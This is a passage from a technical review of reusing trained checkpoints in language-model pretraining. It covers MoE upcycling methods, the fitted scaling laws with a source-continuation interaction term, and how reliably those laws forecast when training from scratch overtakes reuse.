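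Identical starting weights matter less if the developer decides what each expert learns. Cao and colleagues copied the dense block, assigned one copy to law and another to biomedicine, and updated only the router and the relevant expert when training on each subject. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 68.4 on biomedical tests, compared with 51.0 for plain upcycling with all parameters trained. Freezing the rest of the model probably explains most of that gap, because ordinary fine-tuning also lowered the dense model's score, from 66.2 to 50.7.

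### When data are scarce

Random changes to the experts are riskier when there is little data to repair them with. In *SPRI*, Shan, Mao and colleagues (2026) upcycled a small speech model and trained it to translate English speech into 15 languages, using about 6,900 hours of recordings. They measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between experts' final matrices. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better. The shift column gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions moved from those of the original dense model.

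| Method | Expert diversity | Shift from the source | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, fine-tuned | – | 0 | 19.66 |
| Plain upcycling | 0.01% | 1.64 | 17.19 |
| Noise upcycling | 2% | 1.64 | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 99.99% | 4.93 | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 88.02% | 0.12 | 22.24 |

Among the three older methods, those with more diverse experts scored better, but all three did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. SPRI keeps a copy of the original block to process every token and adds routed experts that make small corrections. It builds these corrections with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simple components ordered by size. Different groups of experts receive different components of the block's final matrix, scaled down to about a thousandth of the original's size.

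A second test gives clearer evidence that diversity isn't enough. Shan and colleagues changed only how SPRI fills the experts' final matrices. Plain copies scored 19.64, noisy copies 19.59 and partly redrawn ones 18.94, so adding randomness gave no benefit. SPRI's own components scored 22.24.

The Drop-Upcycling result in the table may come from a version of the method that redraws an unusually large share of the weights. If each expert keeps half of its original weights, two experts still share a quarter of the original weights, so the diversity score should be about 75%. A score of 99.99% suggests that Shan and colleagues redrew almost all of them.

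The SPRI paper argues that the method works because it preserves the source model's behaviour while making the experts differ. But removing the always-active copy of the original block left the BLEU score unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The main experiments also used a single small model and included no MoE trained from scratch for comparison. They therefore show how to adapt a model with little data, but not whether SPRI prevents a long-run slowdown.

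### Evidence beyond 500 billion tokens

Drop-Upcycling has the strongest evidence of any remedy, but its comparisons with from-scratch models end at 500 billion tokens, half the number used to train the source models. At that point, even plain upcycling was still ahead of the from-scratch models on benchmarks. The experiments therefore show that redrawing weights improves an upcycled model, but not that it keeps the model from eventually being overtaken by one trained from scratch.

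Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model trained from scratch would need an impractically large number of tokens to catch up with Drop-Upcycling, because the number of extra tokens other methods needed to reach the same loss showed no clear tendency to shrink. But they acknowledge that the learning-rate schedule may have distorted this measurement, especially after 400 billion tokens, when Drop-Upcycling's lead widened. They suggest repeating the comparison at a constant learning rate.

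The *Marco-MoE* models trained for about 5 trillion tokens after narrow-expert Drop-Upcycling, ten times as many as Nakamura and colleagues' models. The method can therefore produce good models in long runs, but the paper compares upcycling with random initial weights over only 100 billion tokens. Drop-Upcycling also copies the attention blocks without modifying them. If long source training makes those blocks harder to change, as the dense experiments suggest it might, part of the slowdown could remain no matter how different the experts become.

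## The scaling laws for reused checkpoints

The slowdown in reused models is regular enough to write as a formula. Liew and colleagues published one for upcycled models in February 2025 and presented it that July at ICML, a major machine-learning conference:

L = A × D1^−α1 × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

L is the upcycled model's test loss, D1 is the number of source tokens, and D2 is the number of continuation tokens. The other symbols are positive constants that researchers fit to finished runs, and the logarithm is natural. The interaction term, α3 log D1, makes the exponent on D2 depend on how long the source model trained.

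### From two requirements to a formula

Liew and colleagues began with two requirements. For any one source model, the loss should fall as a power law in D2, as it does in ordinary training:

L = a × D2^−α + E

With no continuation tokens, the loss should follow the source model's own power law in D1:

L = A × D1^−α1 + E

The second requirement assumes that copying preserves the source model's outputs. It does in these experiments, because the routers select experts before applying softmax.

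Multiplying the two power laws together almost satisfies both requirements, but D2^−α becomes infinite when D2 is zero. The full formula therefore replaces D2 with 1 + D2. With no continuation tokens, that factor equals 1 and only the source model's power law remains. The added 1 is negligible when there are billions of continuation tokens.

Neither requirement calls for an interaction term, since 1 raised to any exponent is still 1. The term comes from the data. When Liew and colleagues fitted a separate power law in D2 for each amount of source training, the factor a fell as a power of D1. The exponent α also fell, along a straight line when plotted against log D1:

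α = α2 − α3 log D1

Substituting both results into the first power law gives the complete formula. As the source trains for longer, the factor A × D1^−α1 shrinks, so the upcycled model starts from a lower loss. The exponent also shrinks, so each doubling of the continuation tokens removes a smaller share of the remaining loss.

Rearranging the same formula to put the interaction on the source tokens gives them an exponent of −α1 + α3 log D2. The longer the continued training, therefore, the less a well-trained source helps. If D2 grew large enough for α3 log D2 to exceed α1, a longer-trained source would give a worse model.

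### The experiments and the fit

The source models were six dense transformers with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, trained on English web text. Liew and colleagues needed the loss at many training lengths, so they used the same mostly constant learning-rate schedule as Liew and Kato, which requires only one long run. To find the loss for a shorter budget, Liew and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint from that run and trained it briefly while lowering the learning rate. The common cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so each length would have needed its own run from the beginning. They estimate that this would have roughly doubled the GPU-hours. In a test, the two schedules gave similar losses.

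They tuned the peak learning rate separately for each dense and from-scratch MoE model. The upcycled models reused the from-scratch MoE's rate, so a developer who tuned the rate for upcycling might get slightly better results than the law predicts.

To choose the formula, they upcycled the 0.1-billion-parameter model into MoEs with four or eight experts, one or two of them active. For each architecture, they measured the loss at all 25 combinations of five source lengths and five continuation lengths. A full-length run at this size used about 9 billion tokens. They found similar curves when they repeated the experiment with Japanese text and with source code.

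They judged each formula by leave-one-out error. They fitted the constants to 24 of the 25 losses, predicted the missing one, repeated this for every point and took the root mean square of the errors. The alternatives were a formula that adds the two power laws instead of multiplying them, and versions of both without the interaction term. The table gives the errors for eight experts.

| Formula | One active expert | Two active experts |
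|---|---|---|
| Multiplied, with interaction | 0.0105 | 0.0031 |
| Multiplied, no interaction | 0.0180 | 0.0095 |
| Added, with interaction | 0.0167 | 0.0093 |
| Added, no interaction | 0.0430 | 0.0113 |

With two active experts, leaving out the interaction term triples the error. The evidence is weaker with four experts. The chosen formula still had the lowest errors, 0.0111 with one active expert and 0.0081 with two, but one alternative reached 0.0085 with two active.

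Leave-one-out error mostly tests interpolation, because nearly every held-out point has neighbours on the grid. It is good evidence for including the interaction term within the tested range, but it is little evidence about a source model trained for a thousand times as long.

### Sparsity and active parameters

A separate set of runs varied the shape of the MoE. Liew and colleagues defined sparsity, P, as total parameters divided by active parameters, N2, and fitted

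L = B × P^−β1 × N2^(−β2 + β3 log P) + E

with β1 = 0.03, β2 = 0.30 and β3 = −0.01. Because β3 is negative, the interaction here is favourable: sparser models gain more from additional active parameters.

Sparsity helps more than the small value of β1 suggests, because most of its benefit comes through the interaction. For the 0.1-billion-parameter source with two active experts, going from eight experts to 32 raises P from 3.6 to 13.9, and the formula predicts that this lowers the reducible part of the loss by about a quarter. Since the paper rounds β3 to a single digit, the reduction could be anywhere from 15% to 35%.

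This finding needn't contradict Ran and colleagues' results, in which models with 16 experts scored lower than those with eight. Shrinkage in output may have caused those lower scores, and Liew and colleagues' routers avoid it.

The sparsity law is based on a narrow range of runs. The source models had no more than 0.2 billion parameters, and every run used 2.3 billion source tokens and 2.3 billion continuation tokens. The largest source was therefore trained on only about 10 tokens per parameter, so the law doesn't cover overtrained sources. The law's form is also unsettled. In their ICML slides, Liew and colleagues give a simpler version that adds separate terms for sparsity and active parameters, with no interaction between them.

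### Adding model size

To forecast the loss of larger models, Liew and colleagues fixed the architecture at eight experts with two active and added the size term from the Chinchilla law:

L = A × D1^−α1 × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + B × N1^−β + E

N1 is the size of the dense source model. The number of active parameters is always 1.75 times N1 in this design, so the formula needs no separate term for them. Another formula that met the same requirements was rejected because fitting it gave negative exponents, which would mean that loss rises with more data or a larger model.

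A single formula for dense, from-scratch MoE and upcycled training also fitted poorly, so the researchers fitted separate laws. They estimated E from the dense and from-scratch MoE runs, then fixed it at 0.165 for the upcycled runs.

| Training | A | α or α1 | α2 | α3 | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense from scratch | 8.83 | 0.088 | – | – | 12.3 | 0.116 |
| MoE from scratch | 32.0 | 0.161 | – | – | 7.05 | 0.080 |
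| Upcycled MoE | 16.3 | 0.043 | 0.085 | 0.000798 | 8.53 | 0.112 |

Suppose a developer can choose between a source checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens and one trained on 10 trillion. The natural logarithms of these token counts are 23.0 and 29.9, so choosing the larger count lowers the exponent on D2 from 0.085 − 0.0184 = 0.067 to 0.085 − 0.0239 = 0.061. Doubling D2 then removes 4.1% of the token-dependent loss instead of 4.5%. The scaling factor, A × D1^−α1, falls by 26% (1,000^−0.043 = 0.74).

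| Continuation tokens | Token term, 10 billion source tokens | Token term, 10 trillion source tokens | Lead of the longer-trained source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| 100 billion | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 10 trillion | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Under this law, the longer-trained source stays ahead at any practical training length, though its lead shrinks by more than half over the range in the table. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the experiments, in which the longest source run used 74 billion tokens.

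Liew and colleagues report a root mean square error of 0.015 on validation points and say the law extrapolates well. With 10 billion source tokens and 100 billion continuation tokens, lowering the loss by 0.015 would take about 22% more continuation tokens, even though 0.015 is small relative to a loss of 2 or 3 nats. The published constants come from a final fit to all the data, so the validation error was measured with slightly different constants.

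### Problems with the fitted constants

With its fitted constants, the law doesn't meet the second requirement. For a 0.1-billion-parameter source trained on 10 billion tokens, the dense law gives a loss of 2.78. The upcycled law with no continuation tokens should give about the same loss, but it gives 7.30, and it takes about 0.9 billion continuation tokens to fall to 2.78. Liew and colleagues expect some mismatch because raising the learning rate after copying temporarily raises the loss, but that can't plausibly account for a gap of 4.5 nats. The constants evidently describe continuations of a billion tokens or more, so a developer shouldn't use them for very short ones.

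The estimated strength of the interaction also depends heavily on how the law is fitted. When Liew and colleagues fitted the same architecture at a single model size, they got an α3 of 0.008, ten times its value in the joint fit. A tenfold increase in source tokens lowers the exponent on D2 by about 0.018 under the single-size fit and 0.002 under the joint fit.

Much of this difference probably comes from the floor, the part of the loss that more tokens can't remove. When the loss falls from 2.6 to 2.5, its height above the floor shrinks by 7% if the floor is 1.25, but by 25% if the floor is 2.2. The higher floor therefore leads to larger exponents for the same curve. The single-size fit estimated the floor directly, while the joint fit calculated it from the size term and E.

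The loss floor E, at 0.165 nats, looks unrealistically low. It would mean that a perfect model typically gives the right next token a probability of 85%, which is hard to believe for ordinary web text. The losses of small models never get close enough to E to show its true value, so the constants can fit those models well and still be wrong for much larger ones.

### Stacking, widening and continued pretraining

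In October 2025, Liew and Kato tested the same formula in dense-model experiments with continued training, stacking and widening, which took more than 450 runs. Stacking doesn't preserve the source's outputs, so they derived the formula slightly differently, by requiring the loss to follow a power law in D1 for any fixed D2 and a power law in D2 for any fixed D1.

They compared the law with three alternatives without an interaction term. One multiplies the power laws, another adds them, and the third is a hybrid, (A × D1^−α1 + F) × D2^−α2 + E, in which part of the loss depends only on continuation tokens. The table gives leave-one-out errors, in thousandths, for a 0.1-billion-parameter source, with 25 losses for each method.

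| Second stage | With interaction | Multiplied | Added | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Mathematics | 1.7 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Code, with 25% web text mixed in | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Code, source taken before its rate decayed | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Widened to twice the size | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| Stacked to twice the size | 2.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
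| Stacked to four times the size | 2.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| Stacked twice, source taken before its rate decayed | 3.0 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 8.8 |

The interaction term improves the fit in every row, so it is unlikely to be specific to MoEs. It matters most for stacking, where omitting it nearly triples the error. For plain continued training on code, the improvement is only 0.0005.

Liew and Kato also tried a formula that adds the two token counts, as if the second stage continued the first. Its errors ranged from 21 to 32 thousandths, far above every figure in the table. Such errors are unsurprising when a model changes size or moves to a different kind of text, but they rule out the simplest forecasting method.

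They then fitted joint laws to models of up to 1 billion parameters and held out the 10% of points with the lowest losses to test extrapolation. For stacking, N is the size before the model doubles.

| Training | A | α or α1 | α2 | α3 | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text from scratch | 10.383 | 0.092 | – | – | 10.085 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Stacked, web text | 33.394 | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.003 | 22.471 | 0.173 | 0.041 |
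| Code from scratch | 8.143 | 0.113 | – | – | 27.286 | 0.234 | 0.105 |
| Continued on code | 15.062 | 0.048 | 0.126 | 0.001 | 27.234 | 0.238 | 0.105 |

Raising D1 from 10 billion to 10 trillion lowers the stacked model's exponent from 0.050 to 0.029, a much steeper fall than for upcycling. Its scaling factor drops by 45%. For continued training on code, the same increase lowers the exponent from 0.103 to 0.096 and the scaling factor by 28%. These figures are approximate because the table gives α3 to only one significant digit.

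The single-size constants for stacking have a more serious problem. The paper lists α2 as 0.350 and α3 as 0.017. With natural logarithms and D1 in tokens, the exponent on D2 would reach zero at about 0.9 billion source tokens, and models stacked from longer-trained sources would get worse with further training. But the paper tested sources trained for up to 9 billion tokens, and the stacked models kept improving. The listed constants must either use different units from the joint law or contain a mistake, so a developer can't use them in the formula as listed.

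### Very long continuations

A scaling law with an interaction term implies that a model started from a shorter-trained checkpoint will eventually overtake one started from a longer-trained checkpoint. For stacking, this should happen when log D2 equals α1/α3. The published constants put the crossing near 4 trillion tokens, but rounding in those constants alone could place it anywhere from about 50 billion to more than 1,000 trillion.

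Liew and Kato looked for the crossing in two long experiments. They doubled the size of a 15-million-parameter model by stacking and trained it on up to 27.7 billion tokens, nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter of the source model. The final losses of models started from four checkpoints were between 3.051 and 3.056, too close to tell apart because repeated runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.006.

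The second experiment doubled a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Starting from a source trained on 74 billion tokens rather than 9 billion lowered the loss by 0.0083 nats after 148 billion continuation tokens and by 0.0043 after 258 billion, with estimated noise of at most 0.0016. These results support convergence well, since eight times as much source training made very little difference by the end, but nobody has clearly observed the reversal. The curves also bent slightly upwards in the longest continuations, so the power law in D2 may be starting to fail there.

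### A cap and a toy model

The formula must also fail when source training is extremely long. When D1 exceeds e^(α2/α3), the exponent on D2 changes sign, so further training would raise the loss. For the stacking law, this limit is about 10^17 tokens, thousands of times more than any developer uses. Liew and Kato expect the law to break down well before that.

They suggest replacing D1 in the formula with an effective number of source tokens:

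D̂1 = 1 / (1/D1 + 1/Dmax)

Dmax is the most the model can usefully learn from the first stage, measured in tokens. If Dmax were 1 trillion, a source trained on 100 billion tokens would count as 91 billion, one trained on 1 trillion as 500 billion, and one trained on 10 trillion as 909 billion. Beyond that, more source training would hardly change either the starting loss or the later rate of learning.

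The cap keeps the exponent positive if Dmax is below e^(α2/α3), but Liew and Kato don't estimate Dmax. They took the cap's form from earlier research on MoE scaling, where it served a similar purpose. The cap corrects the formula's behaviour at the extreme but doesn't explain why source training slows later learning.

Their toy model, the tree of features in which source training adds branches, is meant to supply that explanation. A tree with k branches at every fork has about k^d features at depth d. Suppose deeper features are harder to learn, and the average difficulty is fixed. The most random distribution that fits these conditions gives each depth a total probability proportional to e^(−λd). Dividing this among the k^d features at that depth gives the r-th most common feature a probability proportional to r^−(1+α), where α = λ/log k.

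If a model has learned the D most common features, its remaining loss is the total probability of all the rarer ones, which falls as D^−α. If source training multiplies k by D1^δ, where δ is a positive constant, the exponent becomes

λ / (log k + δ log D1) ≈ α − θ log D1

where θ = λδ/(log k)². The right-hand side has the same form as the exponent in their scaling law.

The two sides match approximately, and only while δ log D1 is much smaller than log k. When these two quantities are equal, the left-hand side is α/2 but the right-hand side is zero. The toy model's exact exponent never turns negative, so it differs from the scaling law for long-trained sources and makes the cap unnecessary. A precise enough experiment could distinguish the scaling law's straight line from the toy model's flattening curve.

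The toy model also leaves out the better start that longer source training provides. It doesn't represent added layers or copied experts, so it can't show why stacking slows learning more than continued training on code does. Because δ isn't measured independently, the model can't predict α3 before someone runs the reuse experiments.

Similar logarithmic terms appear where no weights are reused. *Joint Scaling Laws for Mixture of Experts*, based on 270 models with up to 5 billion parameters, lets the exponents on model size and data change with the logarithm of an adjusted number of experts. There is a mathematical reason to expect this form. Taking the logarithm of the token term in Liew and colleagues' law gives

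log A − α1 log D1 − α2 log D2 + α3 (log D1 × log D2)

The last part, the interaction term, is the simplest way to let the effect of one variable depend on another. Many mechanisms could produce this pattern over a limited range, so a good fit does little to identify the cause. Liew and colleagues call the term "theoretically unexplained".

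## Forecasting the break-even point and testing the forecast

With one scaling law for upcycled models and another for models trained from scratch, a developer can in principle calculate the break-even point before training anything. Liew and colleagues published both laws for an MoE with eight experts per layer, two of them active. If both runs use D tokens, their losses are equal when

32.0 × D^−0.161 + 7.05 × N1^−0.080 = 16.3 × D1^−0.043 × D^(−0.085 + 0.000798 log D1) + 8.53 × N1^−0.112

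The left side is the from-scratch model's loss and the right side is the upcycled model's. Both omit the constant E, which is the same for the two models. The developer fills in the source model's size N1 and its training tokens D1, then searches for the D that makes the two sides equal. The upcycled model has the lower loss as long as the left side is larger.

The losses and crossings calculated below from this equation use the published, rounded constants. They aren't results that the paper reports.

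### A threshold for one special case

Liew and colleagues wanted to explain why from-scratch models caught up so late in Komatsuzaki and colleagues' experiments and so early in OLMoE's. They defined a threshold, D*, at which three token counts are equal: those used to train the source, those used after copying, and those a from-scratch model needs to reach the same loss. The catch-up share at this point is exactly 100%. They solved the equation numerically and fitted an approximate formula to the answers:

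D* ≈ 4 × (N1/10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N1/10⁹)) billion tokens

| Source parameters | D* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 25 billion tokens |
| 1 billion | 4 billion tokens |
| 7 billion | 1.2 billion tokens |
| 70 billion | 0.4 billion tokens |

The paper counts upcycling as efficient only if the from-scratch model needs more tokens to catch up than the source model was trained on. A developer who already has the checkpoint has no reason to apply that test, so upcycling can be worthwhile for more continuation tokens than these figures suggest. The caption of the paper's graph is misleading here, because it describes the figures more or less as the maximum. For a 1-billion-parameter source trained on 2 trillion tokens, the laws predict a loss of 2.22 after 4 billion continuation tokens with upcycling, against 2.42 from scratch. OLMoE's upcycled model kept its lead for about 500 billion tokens, 125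 times D*.

For large models, the special case hardly ever arises. Nobody is likely to have a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint trained on only 0.4 billion tokens.

The threshold is also sensitive to small changes in the constants. With the rounded constants, the curves for a 1-billion-parameter source cross at 3 billion tokens instead of 4 billion, and again at about 540 billion. Between these points, the from-scratch model has the lower loss, but by less than 0.02 nats. For a 0.1-billion-parameter source, the curves never cross with the rounded constants, whereas the formula gives a crossing at 25 billion tokens.

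### Dividing a compute budget

Liew and colleagues also used the laws to work out the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. A developer without a checkpoint pays for both stages, at a cost of

C = 6 × N1 × D1 + 10.5 × N1 × D2

where 10.5 is 6 times the 1.75 ratio of active parameters. They searched for the best combination of size, source tokens and continuation tokens, and found that training a dense model or an MoE from scratch always did better.

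The rounded constants are precise enough to compare the two-stage plan with an MoE trained from scratch. With 10²² FLOP, the best two-stage plan uses about a quarter of the compute on the source and reaches a loss of 1.90, while the MoE reaches 1.83. The dense model's calculated loss is 1.92, slightly worse than the two-stage plan's, but rounding could easily account for the difference.

A developer with finished checkpoints in several sizes has a different problem: which one to upcycle. Only the second stage now uses compute, so a larger source leaves fewer tokens. At the best split, a 1% increase in size and a 1% increase in tokens would lower the loss equally, which gives

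D2 ∝ N1^(β/(α2 − α3 log D1))

Here β is 0.112, the value from the upcycled law. Meta trained each of its Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. With these models as sources, the denominator is 0.062, so D2 should grow roughly as N1^1.8. A source ten times larger would need about 60 times as many continuation tokens.

With the rounded constants, upcycling the 7-billion-parameter model is the best choice when the budget covers about 4 billion tokens at that size, and upcycling the 70-billion-parameter model is best when it covers about 270 billion. These figures compare source sizes, so someone with a single 7B checkpoint can't use them to decide when to stop training it. They also extrapolate to source models up to 70 times larger than any in the experiments.

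### The forecast for OLMoE

OLMoE's upcycling experiment is a good test of the laws because it used the same number of experts and the laws were fitted without its results. This table gives the forecast for a 1-billion-parameter source trained on 2 trillion tokens, with leads calculated before rounding.

| Tokens in each run | Upcycled loss | From-scratch loss | Upcycled model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
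| 10 billion | 2.149 | 2.294 | 0.145 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.051 | 0.055 |
| 500 billion | 1.900 | 1.927 | 0.026 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1.802 | 1.819 | 0.0165 |
| 50 trillion | 1.676 | 1.708 | 0.032 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that the from-scratch model caught up with the upcycled model at about 500 billion tokens. The scaling laws predict that the upcycled model would still be ahead at that point, and that the from-scratch model would need about 750 billion tokens to match it. The laws therefore forecast a marginal saving of a third where the experiment found none.

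The forecast curves never cross. The gap between them shrinks until 3.2 trillion tokens, then widens. Using OLMo-1B's parameter count of 1.3 billion lowers the smallest gap to about 0.013 nats, but the curves still don't cross.

The laws predict a catch-up share of about 37% after 500 billion continuation tokens, well below the 120% that Komatsuzaki and colleagues reported for T5. A developer who only wanted to know whether upcycling would save as much compute as the whole source run used would have got the right answer from this forecast.

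A simple rule of thumb gives a closer estimate of the break-even point. Komatsuzaki and colleagues recommended upcycling when the new training budget is less than the compute used to train the source checkpoint. For OLMo-1B, that limit would be about 1.1 trillion MoE tokens, roughly double the observed break-even point.

The choice between the forecast and the observation affects decisions about whether to upcycle. Tao and colleagues based their decision to train from scratch on OLMoE's observed crossing, although the fitted scaling laws still predict a 0.017-nat advantage for upcycling in a 5-trillion-token run. They cite the laws only for the general point that whether upcycling is worthwhile depends on how much compute has gone into the source checkpoint and how much training remains.

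### Four more tests from Skywork

Wei and colleagues' Skywork experiments also used eight experts with two active, so they provide four more tests. Their source model had 0.3 billion parameters. T5 can't be used as a test because its architecture, routing and number of experts all differ from those in the laws.

| Source | Source tokens | Continuation tokens | Forecast lead of the upcycled model | Observed |
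|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, early checkpoint | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0.000 | About level |
| Skywork, early checkpoint | 100 billion | 300 billion | −0.015 | From-scratch model ahead |
| Skywork, late checkpoint, low learning rate | 300 billion | 100 billion | 0.026 | From-scratch model ahead |
| Skywork, late checkpoint, higher learning rate | 300 billion | 300 billion | 0.009 | From-scratch model ahead |
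| OLMo-1B | 2 trillion | 500 billion | 0.026 | About level |
| OLMo-1B | 2 trillion | 610 billion | 0.024 | From-scratch model ahead |

Both forecasts for the early checkpoint are right, though the exact zero is partly luck. All the other forecasts favour upcycling too much. The early checkpoint's 100 billion source tokens are close to the 74 billion in Liew and colleagues' longest source run, while the other sources had trained for much longer. The laws may therefore overestimate what a developer gains from a long-trained source. Learning rates are another possible explanation for Skywork's late checkpoint, since both of its upcycled versions had lower peak rates than the from-scratch model. Two experiments are too few to separate these explanations.

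The first row is a direct measurement of D*, because the source, upcycled and from-scratch runs all used 100 billion tokens and the two MoEs performed about equally well. The published formula gives 10 billion tokens for a source of this size. Under the fitted laws, however, the losses of the two MoEs differ by at most 0.004 nats between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens. The tenfold error in D* arises because the two loss curves are so close over this range that their crossing is hard to locate.

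### Why small errors move the crossing so far

The same problem affects any forecast of a break-even point. In the OLMoE calculation, multiplying the token count by e (about 2.7) at 500 billion tokens lowers the from-scratch loss by 0.067 nats and the upcycled loss by 0.056, so the gap narrows by only 0.011. Each 0.011 nats of error in the predicted gap therefore moves the crossing by roughly a factor of e.

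Liew and colleagues' scaling law for upcycled models had a validation error of 0.015 nats. An error of that size would move the forecast break-even point by a factor of e^1.3, or about four, in either direction. If the true break-even point were 500 billion tokens, the forecast could be anywhere from 130 billion to 1.9 trillion.

Even this range depends on approximating the curves as straight lines. If the from-scratch curve is lowered by 0.026 nats so that the curves cross at the observed 500 billion tokens, an error of 0.015 nats in one direction moves the crossing to about 190 billion tokens. With the same error in the other direction, the curves never meet.

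The from-scratch law has errors of its own, and rounding the constants adds more. In the worst case, where every constant is off by half a unit in its last published digit and all these errors shift the gap in the same direction, the gap at 500 billion tokens would change by nearly 0.06 nats, more than twice the gap itself. Liew and colleagues' full-precision constants might therefore give a crossing close to the observed one.

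A validation error of 0.015 nats is respectable for predicting a single model's loss. Forecasting the break-even point is a much harder test because it depends on the small difference between two predicted losses.

### What happens at extreme lengths

With unlimited tokens, the token terms in each law vanish and the predicted loss depends only on model size. For a 1-billion-parameter source model, that loss is about 1.51 nats with training from scratch and 1.00 nats after upcycling, or a typical probability of about 22% and 37% for the correct token.

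Both limits describe the same architecture trained on the same kind of text. Inherited weights might leave some lasting advantage or handicap, but a half-nat difference isn't believable. The gap arises because Liew and colleagues fitted the size terms separately, on runs too short to show where either curve levels off.

This explains why the forecast gap in the OLMoE table widens after 3.2 trillion tokens. The from-scratch curve is steeper at first but flattens towards a higher limit than the upcycled curve. Lowering the from-scratch curve so that the two cross at 500 billion tokens doesn't solve the problem, because the upcycled model would then move ahead again at about 30 trillion. The laws can't reliably predict which method does better in a very long run, even though that prediction is one of the main reasons for wanting a forecast.

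One remedy would be to fit the two laws together and require them to approach the same limit. Liew and colleagues found that a single law for dense, from-scratch and upcycled training fitted poorly, but they don't report a version that shares only the size term.

### Two different crossings

A model trained from scratch may overtake a reused one, which affects whether to reuse a checkpoint at all. A model made from a briefly trained checkpoint may also overtake one made from a longer-trained checkpoint, which affects the choice of checkpoint. Liew and Kato (2025) predict both kinds of overtaking in *From Acceleration to Saturation*, an earlier title for their study of stacking and continued training.

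They report the first crossing for a 0.5-billion-parameter model stacked to double its size. The stacked models started ahead of a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, whatever the length of source training, but the from-scratch model eventually overtook them. The text doesn't give the token count at the crossing. After 258 billion tokens, the stacked models had losses of 2.162 to 2.166. For a from-scratch model of that size, the paper's scaling law predicts a loss of 2.106, and Liew and colleagues' earlier dense law, fitted to the same web text, predicts 2.145. Both predictions are lower than the stacked models' losses, which puts the crossing before 258 billion tokens.

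Liew and Kato's published threshold for stacking, D* as defined before, is very different. They estimate it at 13 trillion tokens for a 100-billion-parameter source, and it rises as the source gets smaller. For a 0.5-billion-parameter source, their formula gives about 100 trillion tokens. But in their experiment at that size, with a source trained on 74 billion tokens, the stacked model was already behind at 258 billion tokens. Training the source longer would help only slightly, since going from 9 billion to 74 billion source tokens lowered the loss by just 0.004. At this size, the formula's estimate appears too high by a factor of several hundred.

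The published constants are rounded too coarsely for us to tell where the error comes from. The paper gives α3 for stacking as 0.003, and the rounding of that constant alone could change the token term by more than a third at these lengths.

The second crossing remains unconfirmed. Among the smallest stacked models in Liew and Kato's long runs, the one with the least source training had a lower loss than the one with the most, by 0.004 nats after 9 billion continuation tokens and 0.008 after 18 billion. After 28 billion, its loss was 0.002 nats higher, a difference well within the noise.

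For upcycled models, this crossing is where log D2 = α1/α3. With the joint law's constants, that is at about 10²³ continuation tokens, billions of times more than any developer has used. With the constants fitted at a single model size for the same architecture, it is at about 6 billion. Because of rounding, the lower estimate could be anywhere from 1 billion to 50 billion, which is still far below 10²³. In the experiments at this size, which used up to about 9 billion continuation tokens, the longer-trained sources were still ahead. A developer choosing between two otherwise similar checkpoints therefore has no good evidence for preferring the less trained one.

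### Pilot runs

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training both options briefly with the actual checkpoint, data and target architecture. The developer then has to extrapolate only to longer training, not across model sizes or source lengths.

Each pilot run needs its own tuned learning rate. With Liew and colleagues' mostly constant schedule, a single run provides losses at several lengths, and the better pilot can continue at the constant rate as the main run. For a planned run of 5 trillion tokens, two 100-billion-token pilots would take 4% of the planned compute. Only the worse pilot's 2% would be wasted, along with the short stretches of falling learning rate needed for each measurement.

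Fitting a general law takes more runs, though they can be small. Liew and colleagues estimate that the runs for their joint law took about 4,900 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, around three quarters of it for upcycled training, which has to be repeated for each source checkpoint. Liew and Kato estimate that their whole project took about 3,000 GPU-hours. The same estimation method gives about 255,000 GPU-hours for training an MoE upcycled from a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens.

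The developer needs to compare upcycling with training from scratch at several training lengths, because a single comparison doesn't show how quickly the gap between them is closing. He et al. found upcycling clearly better at a small fixed budget, but left open whether this would hold with more compute.

Choosing how to extrapolate the gap is still difficult. Suppose two pilots produced exactly the losses forecast for OLMoE. If the gap is plotted against the logarithm of tokens, a straight line through its values at 10 billion and 100 billion tokens reaches zero at about 410 billion. A line through the values at 50 billion and 100 billion reaches zero at about 670 billion. Under the laws used to generate these losses, the gap never reaches zero. Later measurements are more informative because they show whether the gap is closing more slowly.

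Random variation between runs adds to the uncertainty. Liew and Kato repeated the final stage of their larger stacked model with different random seeds and estimated this variation at about 0.0015 nats. With that much noise in each loss, the 670-billion estimate becomes a range of roughly 480 billion to 940 billion, before allowing for curvature. A developer should report such a range and try more than one shape of curve.

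Reuse is the better choice if the planned run is much shorter than every estimate of the break-even point, and training from scratch is better if the run is much longer than all of them. For lengths within the range of estimates, a wrong choice matters less. In this example, upcycling for a run 40% longer than the break-even point would give a loss about 0.01 nats higher than training from scratch, and training the upcycled model on about a sixth more tokens could close that gap.

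## Checkpoint reuse in published large training runs

Developers have also reused checkpoints in full-scale training runs, including the run for LongCat-Flash, a 2025 MoE with 560 billion total parameters. Their reports show which methods they trust for expensive runs, but are weaker evidence of how much compute reuse saves, because few developers also train the same large model from random weights for comparison.

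Many other models start from an existing model's weights and keep its size. Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B, for example, is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with further training on Japanese text. Such ordinary continued training doesn't test whether a larger or sparser model should start from copied weights.

### Stacking at the start of a 20-trillion-token run

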